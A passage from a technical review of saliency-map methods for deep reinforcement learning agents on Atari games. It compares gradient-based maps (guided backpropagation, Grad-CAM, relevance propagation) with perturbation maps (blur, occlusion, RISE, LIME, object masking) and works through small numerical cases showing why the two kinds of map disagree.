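*Striving for Simplicity*, the paper that introduced guided backpropagation, changes the backward pass itself. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) reports cleaner pictures than an earlier method, the deconvolutional network. In the ordinary pass, a ReLU blocks the signal only if its own output was 0. In guided backpropagation it also blocks any negative signal that arrives from above:

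*R*(below) = *R*(above) if the ReLU's output and *R*(above) are both positive, and 0 otherwise

Guided backpropagation takes one backward pass, but the researcher has to replace the backward rule at every ReLU, and the result is no longer a derivative. For the white ball in network A, the two ReLUs receive signals of +4 and −4, which cancel in the true derivative. Guided backpropagation drops the −4 and leaves a score of 4. Network B computes the same logit, but its score is 0 at both brightnesses.

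The rule can also hide evidence against an action. Suppose a unit detects an enemy above the agent and lowers the logit for "up". The signal reaching that unit is negative, so the rule blocks it, and the enemy can be missing from the map for "up" even though it is why the agent stays put. The map can still contain negative scores because there is no ReLU between the first layer's weights and the pixels. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) uses a stricter version that requires every derivative along the path to be positive, down to the pixel.

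Smilkov and colleagues found that guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps of photographs but often failed on uniform backgrounds, and was the worst of the methods they compared at separating two objects of different classes. Rosynski and colleagues rated guided backpropagation the best and most stable method for every agent and game they tried, even though Atari screens are mostly uniform background. In Breakout, it marked the ball and the area where the agent breaks through the wall, but it marked the paddle only faintly.

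They also used it to find two programming errors in a Seaquest agent. The agent scored over 3,000 points despite the errors, so the score alone would not have revealed them. The advantage stream's map looked normal, but the value stream's map was strong and chaotic, which led them to a wrongly connected layer and a mistake in how the streams merged.

That success shows that the maps respond to gross faults in a network, but it does not show that the network uses the bright pixels. Weight-randomisation checks on image classifiers suggest that guided backpropagation behaves partly like an edge detector. Rosynski and colleagues dispute this for game agents, but they rely on how the maps look, and their list of experiments includes no weight-randomisation check. They also find that better agents' maps have strong positive scores surrounded by negative ones, and they compare this pattern to the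 Laplacian filter, a standard tool for finding edges. They believe the network has learned to detect whole objects this way, but an edge detector would produce much the same pattern.

### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (2016) stops the backward pass at a convolutional layer, usually the last. Each filter *k* in that layer produces a grid of outputs, *A*(*k*), showing where on the screen it responds. Grad-CAM averages the derivative of *s* over all the positions in the grid to get one weight per filter, α(*k*), and adds up the grids:

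*L* = ReLU(Σ α(*k*) *A*(*k*)), summed over all filters *k*

The researcher then enlarges *L* to the size of the frame. This takes less computation than one full backward pass and removes most speckle, but the map is coarse. In Greydanus and colleagues' network, each cell in the 5 × 5 grid corresponds to a block of 16 × 16 pixels, so the map can't separate a ball and paddle that fall in the same block.

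In *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games*, Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata (2019) applied Grad-CAM to the chosen action's logit in A3C agents. In Pong, a partly trained agent's map followed the ball as the agent moved to meet it. The fully trained agent had found a shot that won every point, and it spent much of its time waiting in a corner. In the shooting game BeamRider, the maps highlighted approaching enemies but also the icons for the agent's unused torpedoes, even on frames where the chosen action could not fire one.

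Some of Weitkamp and colleagues' other maps were hard to explain. They showed a vertical bar at the top of the Seaquest screen, scattered patches, or a faint glow over the whole Pong field except the ball. The researchers suggest that the scattered maps mean the agent was indifferent between actions, and that highlights beside moving objects might reflect the agent computing trajectories.

Rosynski and colleagues also found that Grad-CAM maps were often inverted, with the objects dark and their surroundings bright. This was more common for poorly trained agents and higher layers.

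The averaging step may explain many of these inversions. In a photograph, a dog is evidence for "dog" wherever it appears, but in Pong a ball above the paddle favours "up" and a ball below it favours "down". Suppose a ball filter has four positions, with a derivative of +1 at the top, where the ball is, and −1 at the other three. The average is −0.5, so Grad-CAM gives the ball a negative score even though the ball raises the logit. The final ReLU sets that score to zero, but Weitkamp and colleagues replace ReLU with ELU, which keeps negative values. If they then rescale the map to run from 0 to 1, the ball becomes black and the empty field grey, much like their strange Pong map. In line with this explanation, Rosynski and colleagues got an inverted map for the actor of one Breakout agent but a normal one for its critic, whose output presumably depends less on which side of the paddle the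 ball is on.

Rosynski and colleagues got their clearest Grad-CAM maps from the first convolutional layer. But that layer's outputs are little more than filtered copies of the screen, so objects can stand out in them whatever the later layers do. They found that a version of Grad-CAM with the guided rule highlighted fish after 325 training episodes, although the rewards showed no learning until about episode 1,500. They take this as an early sign of learning, but the same caution applies, and they did not compare the maps with those from an untrained network. They also looked for a link between the highlighted objects and the agent's chosen action, such as highlighting of a fish it was about to shoot or avoid, and found none.

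An object's absence from a Grad-CAM map is also weak evidence that the agent ignores it. Weitkamp and colleagues suggest that their Seaquest agent, which never learned to surface for air, had not connected the oxygen bar with dying, because its maps did not highlight the bar. Rosynski and colleagues found that Grad-CAM missed the bar in their agents as well, including one that did surface and whose guided backpropagation map strongly highlighted it. The first agent's failure to surface is therefore better evidence for Weitkamp and colleagues' conclusion than its maps are.

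*Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications* (2022) describes two further Grad-CAM studies on Atari. In one, Joo and colleagues concluded that the maps were more useful to experts than to the general public.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

For Atari agents, Beylier and colleagues mainly used layer-wise relevance propagation, which applies redistribution rules instead of derivatives. Its maps are typically sharper than gradient maps and take fewer network passes than perturbation maps. The team repeated its key results with plain gradients, SmoothGrad and a perturbation method.

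Sundararajan and colleagues object that two networks that give the same output for every input can receive different relevance maps. A difference between two policies' relevance maps therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the policies respond differently to the screen. Plain and integrated gradients don't have this problem, because they depend only on the function the network computes.

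## Computing perturbation maps

Perturbation methods need many runs of the policy but no access to its weights. They differ in which pixels they edit, what they replace them with, and how they turn the outputs into scores.

### The blur method step by step

Greydanus and colleagues start by blurring a copy of the whole frame. Each pixel in the copy is a weighted average of its surroundings, and the weights follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. The method then mixes this copy into the original around one position on the screen:

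*I*′ = (1 − *M*) · *I* + *M* · *A*

Here *I* is the frame, *A* is the blurred copy and *M* is a mask with one weight per pixel. The mask is also Gaussian, with a variance of 25 (a standard deviation of 5 pixels). Its weight should be 1 at the centre, falling to 0.61 five pixels away and 0.14 ten pixels away. A Gaussian probability density with this variance has to be rescaled before it is used as the mask, because it peaks at only 0.006 and would leave the frame almost unchanged.

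The policy then runs on the altered frame. The score for that position is half the squared change in the critic's state value or in the actor's logits. For a map that explains a single move, the change in the chosen action's log-probability is a better score. The mask then moves five pixels, and the process repeats until the positions cover the screen. Finally, the researcher enlarges the grid of scores to the size of the frame and overlays it in colour.

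If a white ball fills one pixel on a black background and the mask is centred on it, the blur leaves about 2% of the ball's brightness in place and spreads the rest over the surrounding pixels. Greydanus and colleagues describe this as adding spatial uncertainty. Some light remains in the area, but the policy can no longer locate the ball exactly. The score therefore measures how much the output depends on the ball's precise position, which may differ from how much it depends on the ball's presence.

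If a logit rises in proportion to the ball's brightness, the score peaks at the ball and falls to 37% of the peak five pixels away and 2% ten pixels away. The one-pixel ball appears on the map as a blob about eight pixels wide at half its peak brightness. The mask determines the blob's size, so the size doesn't show how large an area the policy uses.

Squaring the changes also exaggerates contrast. A region that shifts the state value by 0.1 scores a hundredth as much as one that shifts it by 1. A Jacobian map of absolute values isn't squared, so it makes sense to take the square root of the perturbation scores before comparing the two.

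### What a map costs

On an 80 × 80 frame, steps of five pixels give a grid of 16 × 16 positions, so one map takes 256 forward passes plus one for the unaltered frame. Greydanus and colleagues made videos of episodes 2,000 frames long, each of which needs 512,000 passes on altered frames. Scoring every pixel would take 12.8 million. Each pass returns both the logits and the state value, so the same passes produce the actor's and critic's maps. The passes for one frame don't depend on each other, so a graphics processor can run them in batches.

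### Memory and frame stacks

When a policy has memory units, as Greydanus and colleagues' agents do, each run on a blurred frame must start from the memory the network held just before that frame. Otherwise the map mixes the effect of the blur with the effect of a different starting memory.

It is easy to pair a frame with the wrong memory. *Saliency Generation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a notebook for the open-source library xaitk-saliency, reproduces the method on the original Breakout agent. Its code saves each new frame with the memory that the network would combine with it in play, but computes the maps using the memory from one entry earlier. That memory lacks the previous frame, so the ball appears to jump. The effect on the maps may be small. A researcher can catch such errors by checking that the logits for the unaltered frame match those recorded during play.

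Greydanus and colleagues also perturbed the memory, shrinking its stored values by 1%. In Pong and Breakout, this changed the policy most just before the ball reached the paddle. They call the result preliminary, since any disturbance might affect the policy most at that moment.

When a policy takes a stack of four frames as input, blurring the ball only in the newest frame still lets the policy infer its position from the other three. Blurring the same patch of screen in all four frames may miss the ball in the older ones, because it was somewhere else then. To hide the ball completely, the researcher has to move the patch with it from frame to frame. These perturbations measure different effects, and a Jacobian map used for comparison should cover the same frames as the perturbation map.

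### Covering patches

Occlusion is older and simpler. A square, single-colour patch slides over the image, and each position's score is the original output minus the output with the patch in place. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* used a grey square on photographs to check whether a classifier was responding to an object or to its surroundings.

Because occlusion doesn't square the difference, it keeps the sign. A positive score means covering the region lowers the output, and a negative score means covering it raises the output. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) reports that altering a box around a truck's rear bumper raised the classifier's probability for "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850. A squared score would mark the bumper as important without showing that it counted against the answer. In a game, the sign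 distinguishes an enemy that lowers the value of an action from a target that raises it.

Covering one patch at a time fails when the policy has two sources for the same information. Suppose a logit is 2 if at least one of two objects is visible and 0 if both are hidden. Hiding either object alone doesn't change the logit, so both get a score of zero, although the logit depends entirely on the pair. Methods that hide several regions at once can detect this dependence.

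### Random masks

RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) hides random combinations of regions. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, start with a small grid, such as 7 × 7, and set each cell to 1 or 0 at random. They enlarge the grid smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image, cut out an image-sized piece at a random offset, and multiply the image by the result. Cells set to 0 fade to black. After *N* such masks, the score of pixel λ is

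*S*(λ) = Σ *s*(*I* · *Mᵢ*) *Mᵢ*(λ) / (*N* · E[*M*])

where *s* is the output, *Mᵢ* is the *i*th mask and E[*M*] is the average mask value. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that, if the masks contained only ones and zeros, this would be the average output over all the images in which the pixel stays visible.

In the example with two objects, masks that keep each region half the time hide both objects in a quarter of the runs, so the average output is 1.5. The average is 2 among the runs that keep the first object, and also among those that keep the second, so both objects score 0.5 higher than the background.

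Petsiuk and colleagues used coarse grids because switching thousands of pixels on and off independently can trigger erratic responses from a network and would require far more samples to estimate the scores. Even with 7 × 7 grids, they used 4,000 masks for one image classifier and 8,000 for another, and some of the maps were still noisy.

They built the method for confidence scores such as class probabilities. With Q-values, a large constant part can add noise to the map. If every masked Seaquest frame had a Q-value of 15, for example, no pixel would matter, but the scores would still differ. With 1,000 masks that each keep half the screen, a pixel stays visible in 500 on average, but this count varies by about 16 from pixel to pixel. Because the formula always divides by 500, the scores vary by about 0.5 by chance. That is more than ten times the average gap between the best two actions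 in Wang and colleagues' Seaquest network. Smooth masks reduce the variation somewhat. Dividing each pixel's sum by the total mask weight it received removes the variation in this example.

### Segments

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, first divides the image into segments of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels. It greys out random sets of segments and runs the network on each altered image. It then fits a linear model that predicts the output from which segments are visible, minimising

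Σ π(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))²

Here *f*(*z*) is the network's output for an altered image *z*, *z*′ lists the segments visible in *z*, and *g* is the linear model. The weight π(*z*) is larger for images closer to the original. Each segment's score is its coefficient in *g*.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model may not be faithful if the network is strongly non-linear even near the image. They suggest measuring how well the linear model predicts the network's outputs on altered images and showing the user the result. Researchers comparing maps should also report this measurement, because a LIME map with a poor fit is weak evidence about the policy.

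The result also depends on how the image is divided into segments. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) treats segmentation as a separate step and examines several methods for document images. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that automatic segmentation goes wrong when objects are partly covered or the image is noisy, and lets users draw the segments by hand.

Small objects in Atari games are also hard to segment. According to *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019), LIME's standard setting is 50 segments, or about 140 pixels per segment on an 84 × 84 frame. A ball may then share a segment with a large area of background. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* tried three segmentation algorithms with many settings. One of the algorithms merges segments below a minimum size into their neighbours. The chosen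 minimum was four pixels, so a ball of two or three pixels would have no segment of its own.

### Objects

In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) mask whole game objects. Their program finds the objects by template matching, which slides a small picture of each object over the screen and looks for close matches. The program then paints one object at a time in the background colour and subtracts the new Q-value from the original one. They say this takes 2*k* forward passes for *k* objects, but *k* + 1 should be enough, since the unaltered frame needs to run only once.

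*Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a companion paper, calls objects with positive scores "good" because they bring future reward, and objects with negative scores "bad". But the sign shows only how the object changes the network's estimate. If the network has wrongly learned to link an object with reward, that object will also get a positive score.

Object maps are easy to read and don't split an object between patches. But they show only what the researcher has made templates for, so they would not have revealed a policy's reliance on hint pixels without a template for those pixels.

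A perturbation can also change an object instead of hiding it. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) did this in a game with tanks, cities and forts, turning friends into enemies and big objects into small ones. Unlike a plain Atari screen, that agent's input had separate layers for such properties, so each edit only moved pixels between layers.

The following comparison shows how much computation each method needs. For occlusion, RISE and LIME, it uses the settings that *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* chose for 84 × 84 frames, under a limit of three seconds per map.

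| Method | What each run alters | Altered runs per map |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | One soft-edged spot, every 5 pixels | 256 |
| Occlusion | One 2 × 2 patch | 1,764 |
| RISE | About half the screen, at random | 1,000 |
| LIME | A random set of segments | 1,000 to 2,000 |
| Object masking | One object | One per object |

### Choosing the fill

Every one of these methods has to put something in place of the pixels it removes. This fill can change the map as much as the choice of method does. Take the ball from the previous section, whose logit rises from 0 to 2 as the ball brightens from black to mid-grey and then stays at 2. The table shows how far the logit falls with each fill:

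| Fill | White ball | Dark grey ball |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 2 | 1 |
| Mid-grey | 0 | −1 |
| Blur centred on the ball | 1.93 | 0.98 |

The grey patch makes the white ball look irrelevant, because a grey ball would produce the same logit. The patch also gives the dark ball a negative score, because it brightens the ball instead of removing it.

Greydanus and colleagues object to grey patches because they add edges and colours that were not in the image. A grey square might, for instance, raise a classifier's confidence that the image shows an elephant. They chose blur instead because it removes detail while adding little.

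Fong and Vedaldi's experiments partly support this. They searched for the smallest alteration that would destroy a classifier's confidence, and compared fills of constant colour, random noise and blur. Constant colour and noise more easily produced masks that exploited quirks of the network. One mask put sharp marks in the sky and left the pole it should have deleted. But their method searches for alterations that fool the network, while a sliding patch covers every position in turn, so this problem is probably smaller for ordinary occlusion.

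Blurring can't reveal how much a policy relies on a flat area, because it leaves the area unchanged. In the middle of an empty field, the score is zero for any policy. If an agent steers into a lane because the lane is empty, a blur map can't show it. A large object of one colour may show up only around its edges.

Petsiuk and colleagues add that blurring a small region of a photograph often removes too little, because a good classifier can fill in the details from what remains. This should matter less for a one-pixel ball, which the blur nearly erases.

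Black suits many Atari games better than it suits photographs. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* notes that most Atari backgrounds are close to black, so a black patch acts much like deletion. On a coloured background, it adds a dark object instead. But a black patch changes nothing where the screen is already black, so the Breakout tunnel again gets no saliency. Blur works better here because it spreads colour from the bricks on either side into a narrow gap, and the critic's maps in xaitk-saliency's notebook do respond to holes in the wall.

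A policy can mistake even a blurred patch for an object. In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) trained simulated robot arms to act on camera images. Some agents apparently confused the blurred spot with the target they were meant to reach. Dai and colleagues replaced the blur with a patch from an average frame, computed over many recorded episodes, and obtained maps with fewer artefacts.

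Filling the patch with an average frame works well for moving objects, because averaging blends them into the background. Objects that stay in place, such as a score display or a row of life icons, are still visible in the average, so the patch replaces them with something similar and the map shows little. For a game with a fixed background, a clean picture of that background is a better fill, provided the researcher removes the permanent objects by hand.

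A generative model can also fill the hidden region. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* uses one to paint in plausible content, for both sliding patches and LIME. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) argues for the same approach because masked and blurred images tend to be unlike anything in the training data. If a policy's output changes on such an image, the cause may be the missing object or the unfamiliarity of the image itself. This problem is greatest for RISE and LIME, which can hide half the screen at once.

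*Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) tries to reduce the problem by giving less weight to altered images that look abnormal. This could backfire in a game like Breakout, where every screen has a paddle. A frame without one would always look abnormal, so the paddle would lose saliency however much the policy depended on it.

No fill is neutral, so each map is worth computing with at least two, such as blur and the game's background. A region that is bright with both is less likely to be an artefact of the fill. If a region is bright with only one, the researcher should look at the altered frames before interpreting it. A map's score in fidelity tests also depends heavily on whether the map and the test use the same fill.

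### Patch size and spacing

A large patch is more likely to cover a whole object and needs fewer positions to scan the image. A small patch locates the object more precisely but may hide too little of it to change the output. For photographs, *Grad-CAM* compared squares from 10 × 10 to 90 × 90 pixels and chose 35 × 35 as a compromise between sharp and smooth maps. That choice was based on how the maps looked, and a patch of that size would cover almost a fifth of an 80 × 80 game screen.

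Atari objects need much smaller patches. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* tested squares with sides of 1 to 10 pixels and got the best fidelity scores with single black pixels. But a single-pixel map took about 11 seconds to compute, compared with 2.8 seconds for 2 × 2 patches, so the paper used 2 × 2 patches in its comparison. The fidelity test reveals the screen a few pixels at a time, which may favour fine-grained maps.

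When a patch covers two objects, its score can't show which one mattered. In Pong this happens as the ball reaches the paddle, when the agent's move counts most. With Greydanus and colleagues' mask, a blur centred on the ball still acts at 61% strength on a paddle five pixels away. The researcher can mask the ball alone, the paddle alone and then both. If the effect of masking both differs from the sum of the separate effects, the policy uses the two objects together, and no single map can split the effect between them.

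The spacing between mask positions has to fit the size of the mask. With five-pixel steps, a ball can be up to two pixels from the nearest position in each direction, except at the edge of the screen. For a logit that follows the ball's brightness, this offset can lower the ball's highest score by about 27%. With ten-pixel steps and the same mask, the loss can reach 86%. In a video, the ball's saliency therefore flickers as the ball crosses the grid, even if the policy depends on it equally throughout. Halving the spacing reduces the flicker but takes four times as many runs.

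### A test with known answers

Saliency maps can be tested on Greydanus and colleagues' hint-pixel agents because, unlike with ordinary agents, we know which pixels matter. The hint pixels encoded the expert's move for the overfit agents and were random for the control agents.

Training stopped after three million frames, when all the agents scored at or above human level on average. Greydanus and colleagues could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play. But the blur maps differed clearly in all three games they tested, with the overfit agents' maps highlighting the hint pixels and the control agents' maps highlighting the game itself.

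The control group makes the test stronger. Without it, the bright spots might have meant only that blur maps mark any isolated dot at the top of the screen, but the control agents had dots there too and their maps didn't show the same result. The case was still an easy one, because blur is best at removing a bright dot on a plain background, and the researchers judged the maps by eye. They also reported no Jacobian maps for these agents, so the experiment doesn't show that blur maps find hints that Jacobian maps miss.

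In the student survey, the share who judged the control agent more robust rose from 35.5% without maps to 58.1% with them. The students also said which visual information each agent mainly used. For the overfit agent, 67.7% named the ball when they saw the plain video, and 67.7% named the hint pixels when they saw the maps. For the control agent, the share who named the ball fell from 41.9% without maps to 32.3% with them, probably because the maps also marked the paddle and the bricks.

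Every student saw the plain video first and the maps second, and no group watched the plain video twice. Some of the change could therefore come from seeing the agents a second time, although many students explained in their own words that they had switched because of the dots.

Iyer and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they had 40 people watch clips of Ms. Pac-Man and predict the agent's next move, half using screenshots and half using object saliency maps. The map group was right 58.0% of the time and the screenshot group 56.5%, which is not a significant difference. However, the map group's stills did not show the maze walls, so the maps made up for some missing information. In one trial, 75% of the screenshot group expected the agent to go left for a cherry, while 60% of the map group correctly predicted that it would continue down towards the pellets.

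## Why the maps differ, and under which conditions

Two saliency maps for the same output and frame can disagree because one measures the output's slope with respect to each pixel and the other measures how the output changes when the frame is edited. A short calculation relates the two measurements.

### From slopes to finite changes

Write *x* for the frame, *s* for the chosen output and *g* for its gradient, which has one slope per pixel. An edit such as a blur changes each pixel by some amount, and *d* is the list of these amounts. The output then changes by

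*s*(*x* + *d*) − *s*(*x*) = *g* · *d* + higher-order terms

The term *g* · *d* is the sum, over all pixels, of each pixel's slope at the original frame times its change. The higher-order terms are the rest of the change in the output.

The gradient can change as the edit is gradually faded in, so the exact change in output is the average gradient along the fade, times *d*. Integrated gradients relies on the same fact. With the edited frame as its baseline, its scores add up to the drop in output that the edit causes.

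The maps can differ for only two reasons. The slopes may change between the original frame and the edited one. Even if they don't, the perturbation map multiplies each slope by *d* and adds up the results over a region, while the Jacobian map shows each slope separately.

In a network built only from convolutions, linear layers and ReLUs, the higher-order terms are zero for small enough edits, because the logits are linear until a ReLU switches on or off and the slopes change abruptly. The gradient therefore gives the exact effect of a very faint blur. How strong the blur can get before the two differ depends on the policy and the frame.

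If the output is linear, its blur score is exactly ½(*g* · *d*)², and Greydanus and colleagues' actor score is the sum of this quantity over all the logits. A black patch sets its pixels to zero, so the output falls by the sum of gradient times input over the patch. Both maps therefore match a gradient weighted by what the edit removes, and they need not match the plain Jacobian map.

The Jacobian map of a linear output is the same on every frame. It marks where a change in the input would matter, whether or not anything is there now, while a perturbation map follows the objects that are present. *Policy Distillation with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Efficient Interpretability* (Xing, Nagata and colleagues, 2022) reports something similar for a policy trained in the driving simulator CARLA. The policy's gradient maps looked nearly identical from frame to frame, with a bright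 region in the centre, while its blur maps picked out the vehicles that had come close. The policy was not linear, but its gradients may have changed little between frames.

Perturbation maps also depend on how the pixels are edited. Suppose a linear output has equal weights on a one-pixel ball and the pixels around it. Greydanus and colleagues' blur spreads the ball's light over those neighbours, where it still counts towards the output. Some light is lost because the mask weakens the blur away from its centre, but the output falls by only 26% as much as it would under a black patch. If only the ball's pixel has weight, the output falls by 98% as much. Blur maps therefore show higher saliency where the weights change sharply from one pixel to the next.

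### Why blur maps are easier to read

Greydanus and colleagues suggest that their perturbation maps are more interpretable than Jacobian maps because a blur is a local change that makes sense to a person, whereas moving the image along the gradient tends to produce something that looks nothing like a real screen. They treat the blur score as roughly the squared slope in the direction of the blur, but they don't test whether restricting the direction in this way is what makes the maps readable.

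Reading the score as a slope is unreliable. It is valid only for a small edit, but the blur removes nearly all of a one-pixel ball. It also ignores the size of the edit. The product *g* · *d* is the slope in the direction of *d* multiplied by the length of *d*, which is large at a bright ball and zero in the middle of an empty field.

As a result, some of the clean outlines in a blur map may come from the frame rather than the policy. If an output is linear and its weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance σ², its blur score averages ½σ² times the squared length of *d*, so on average the map shows where the screen has detail. Screen detail can't fully explain the maps, since Greydanus and colleagues describe those of their Breakout and Space Invaders agents as unfocused early in training. But a Breakout wall or a block of aliens is full of edges, and an "unfocused"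 map could still reflect those edges.

Blur maps also combine information over a patch, square it and enlarge the result smoothly. Any of these steps would make a Jacobian map tidier too. To separate the explanations, one could compute the gradient *g* in a single backward pass, calculate ½(*g* · *d*)² for each mask position, and compare the resulting map with the real blur map. One could also smooth the squared gradient with the same mask, ignoring the direction *d*. If this smoothed map were just as readable, restricting the direction would contribute little to the blur map's readability.

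It is also unclear whether the direction of a perturbation is meaningful for the policy or only for a person. Atrey and colleagues point out that pixel edits such as blurring are inconsistent with how the game draws its screens. The policy has never received a smeared ball as input, though one may make sense to a person.

Rosynski and colleagues object that gradients lacking physical meaning are not always a problem, but their best maps came from guided backpropagation rather than plain gradients. The hypothesis remains plausible, though "direction" also involves the contrast of the frame.

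### Four small cases

The maps differ under saturation and redundancy because the slopes change between the original frame and the edited one. Under cancellation and contrast, the slopes are constant, and the maps differ because of how the slopes are weighted and added.

| Case | Output | Jacobian map | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | min(1, 3(1 − *a*)), where *a* is the share of an object removed | Blank: the slope at *a* = 0 is zero | 1 |
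| Cancellation | 5*x*₁ − 5*x*₂ for adjacent pixels | Both pixels bright, at 5 | 0 if both darken equally |
| Contrast | 2*u* + 0.2*v*, where *u* differs from its background by 0.05 and *v* by 0.8 | *u* ten times as bright as *v* | 0.10 for *u*, 0.16 for *v* |
| Redundancy | max(*p*, *q*), with *p* = 1 and *q* = 0.9 | *p* at 1, *q* blank | 0.1 for *p*, 0 for *q* |

Saturation occurs when a policy needs only part of an object to recognise it. In the example, any third of the object is enough, so removing up to two thirds doesn't change the output, and removing the rest takes it from 1 to 0. The Jacobian map is therefore blank, while the perturbation map is bright only if the edit removes more than two thirds of the object. When Greydanus and colleagues' mask is centred five pixels from a one-pixel ball, the blur removes about 60% of the ball and the perturbation score is still zero.

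Cancellation has the opposite effect, producing a speckled Jacobian map and a blank perturbation map. The output depends on the difference between neighbouring pixels, so darkening both by the same amount doesn't change it. The speckle reflects real sensitivity rather than noise, because moving a white ball from *x*₁ to *x*₂ on a black background would change the output from +5 to −5.

A black patch over both pixels would then also reveal the dependence, because only one of them is bright. The weights stay hidden mainly in areas of uniform colour, such as an empty field or the inside of a large object. A Jacobian map speckled all over an empty background may therefore correctly show how the policy would respond if something small appeared there, which a perturbation that leaves the background unchanged cannot show.

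When objects contrast with their surroundings, both maps highlight them but rank them differently. The faint object *u* has ten times the slope of *v*, but removing *v* has more effect because *v* stands out more. A network may well need large weights for a faint object because it is faint, so Jacobian maps will tend to favour such objects. Converting to greyscale can make an object faint, since two quite different colours may have nearly the same brightness.

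Beylier and colleagues trained agents on their own version of Pong with the colours of two balls swapped, and found the same overall pattern of saliency. This is little evidence about whether brightness or contrast affects saliency, because the swap hardly changed the input. The colours were near-white and yellow, which the standard greyscale conversion turns into brightnesses of 236 and 226 out of 255.

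Redundancy makes the Jacobian map bright and the perturbation map faint. For example, if the output is max(*p*, *q*), with *p* = 1 and *q* = 0.9, the derivative is nonzero only for *p*. Yet setting *p* to 0 lowers the output by only 0.1, whereas setting both inputs to 0 lowers it by 1. Both maps leave *q* blank, although *q* alone would keep the output at 0.9.

Games contain plenty of redundant information, sometimes by accident. In one version of Beylier and colleagues' Pong, a second ball earned no reward, but trained agents' saliency maps still showed some saliency on it. Both balls started in the middle of the screen and moved in the same horizontal direction but opposite vertical directions, so their heights mirrored each other until one of them met a paddle. The researchers treat the second ball as an irrelevant cue, but until then an agent could have used it to locate the rewarded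 ball.

### Objects smaller than the patch

The size of an object relative to the blur patch affects the Jacobian and blur maps differently. If a policy's output rises in proportion to the brightness of a one-pixel ball and depends on nothing else, its Jacobian map is a single bright pixel. In its blur map, about 1.3% of the saliency falls on the ball and the rest on background that the policy ignores.

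Beylier and colleagues measured how saliency was divided between objects and background in their Pong agents. More than 60% was on the background in each of the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and blur maps, while layer-wise relevance propagation put more on the objects. These figures don't show that the gradient and blur maps agreed with each other, because background saliency would come from speckle in the gradient maps and from the spread of the mask in the blur maps. The maps also explained the activity of the network's last hidden layer, not an action or a value.

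When objects are close together, the spread of the mask can suggest a false relationship. Atrey and colleagues recorded 1,000 frames of Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, and compared each enemy's saliency with its distance from the player. With blur maps, the correlation was between −0.19 and −0.32 for the five enemies, so closer enemies tended to be slightly more salient. The correlation was weaker with Jacobian maps, between about −0.06 and −0.15, and object maps showed no consistent pattern. They conclude that distance and saliency are at best weakly related.

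The mask could explain the stronger correlation in the blur maps. A blur centred on a nearby enemy also blurs the player, who is almost always salient in this game, so the enemy would score higher even if the agent ignored distance. This explanation is untested, but it fits the weaker result for Jacobian maps, which don't use a mask.

Objects much larger than the patch cause a different problem. If any third of an object is enough for the policy, a patch that hides a tenth of it has no effect wherever it is placed, so both maps are blank over an object that the output depends on entirely. Xing and colleagues chose a blur radius for each task based on the size of the images and the objects in them, using values of 4, 8 and 5. A single radius for every game would probably have missed some objects.

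### Score displays

The digits in a score display are sharp, so a perturbation that erases them changes the image a lot. They also stay in a fixed position, which makes it easy for later layers to attach weights to them. If the chosen output depends on the score at all, perturbation maps should therefore show a bright blob over the whole display, and Jacobian maps should show finer marks within it.

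Atrey and colleagues found that the score in Amidar was often as salient as the player. They report similar trends with object, blur and Jacobian maps, so the methods broadly agreed here. Their agreement doesn't explain what the policy does with the score. During play, the score stays on screen and its digits change. Covering it with a patch measures the response to a screen with no score, while the derivative measures the response to slightly fading or brightening the digits. Neither measures the response to one digit replacing another, such as a 3 becoming a 4.

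High saliency on a displayed score is also weak evidence of learning. In all three versions of Beylier and colleagues' Pong, the scores received the most saliency at the start of training, before the balls and paddles did. These results, which come mainly from relevance propagation, suggest that conspicuous digits can attract saliency in a network that has learned almost nothing.

### Frame stacks

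Stacking frames produces cancellation and redundancy across time steps. The calculated figures in the table below show how much the result depends on whether the researcher edits one frame or all of them.

| What the output computes | Slopes, newest frame first | Newest frame edited | All frames edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion: 5*x*(new) − 5*x*(old), for a white object standing still | 5, −5 | 5 | 0 |
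| Presence: max of the evidence in four frames, 1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.1 | 1 |

Removing a stationary object from only the newest frame greatly changes a motion detector's output, because the object seems to have vanished or moved. Removing it from both frames the detector compares has no effect. A presence detector's output changes much only when all four frames are edited. A map made by editing one frame therefore ranks the motion detector's object far above the presence detector's, and a map made by editing every frame reverses the order.

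The Jacobian map has a separate layer for each frame, so slopes from different frames can cancel only when the layers are merged. For the motion detector, averaging the signed slopes gives zero, while averaging their absolute values gives 5. Rosynski and colleagues warn that positive and negative guided backpropagation scores would cancel if averaged over frames, so they mostly show the layer for the newest frame. Their Grad-CAM maps contain no negative scores, and for agents without an LSTM these maps could also show past positions of the ball and paddle.

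Published comparisons can mix the two conditions. In the formulas Beylier and colleagues give, the blur applies only to the newest frame, while the gradient covers all four input frames. Some of the difference between such maps may therefore come from the older frames rather than from the difference between a slope and a finite change.

### Recurrent memory

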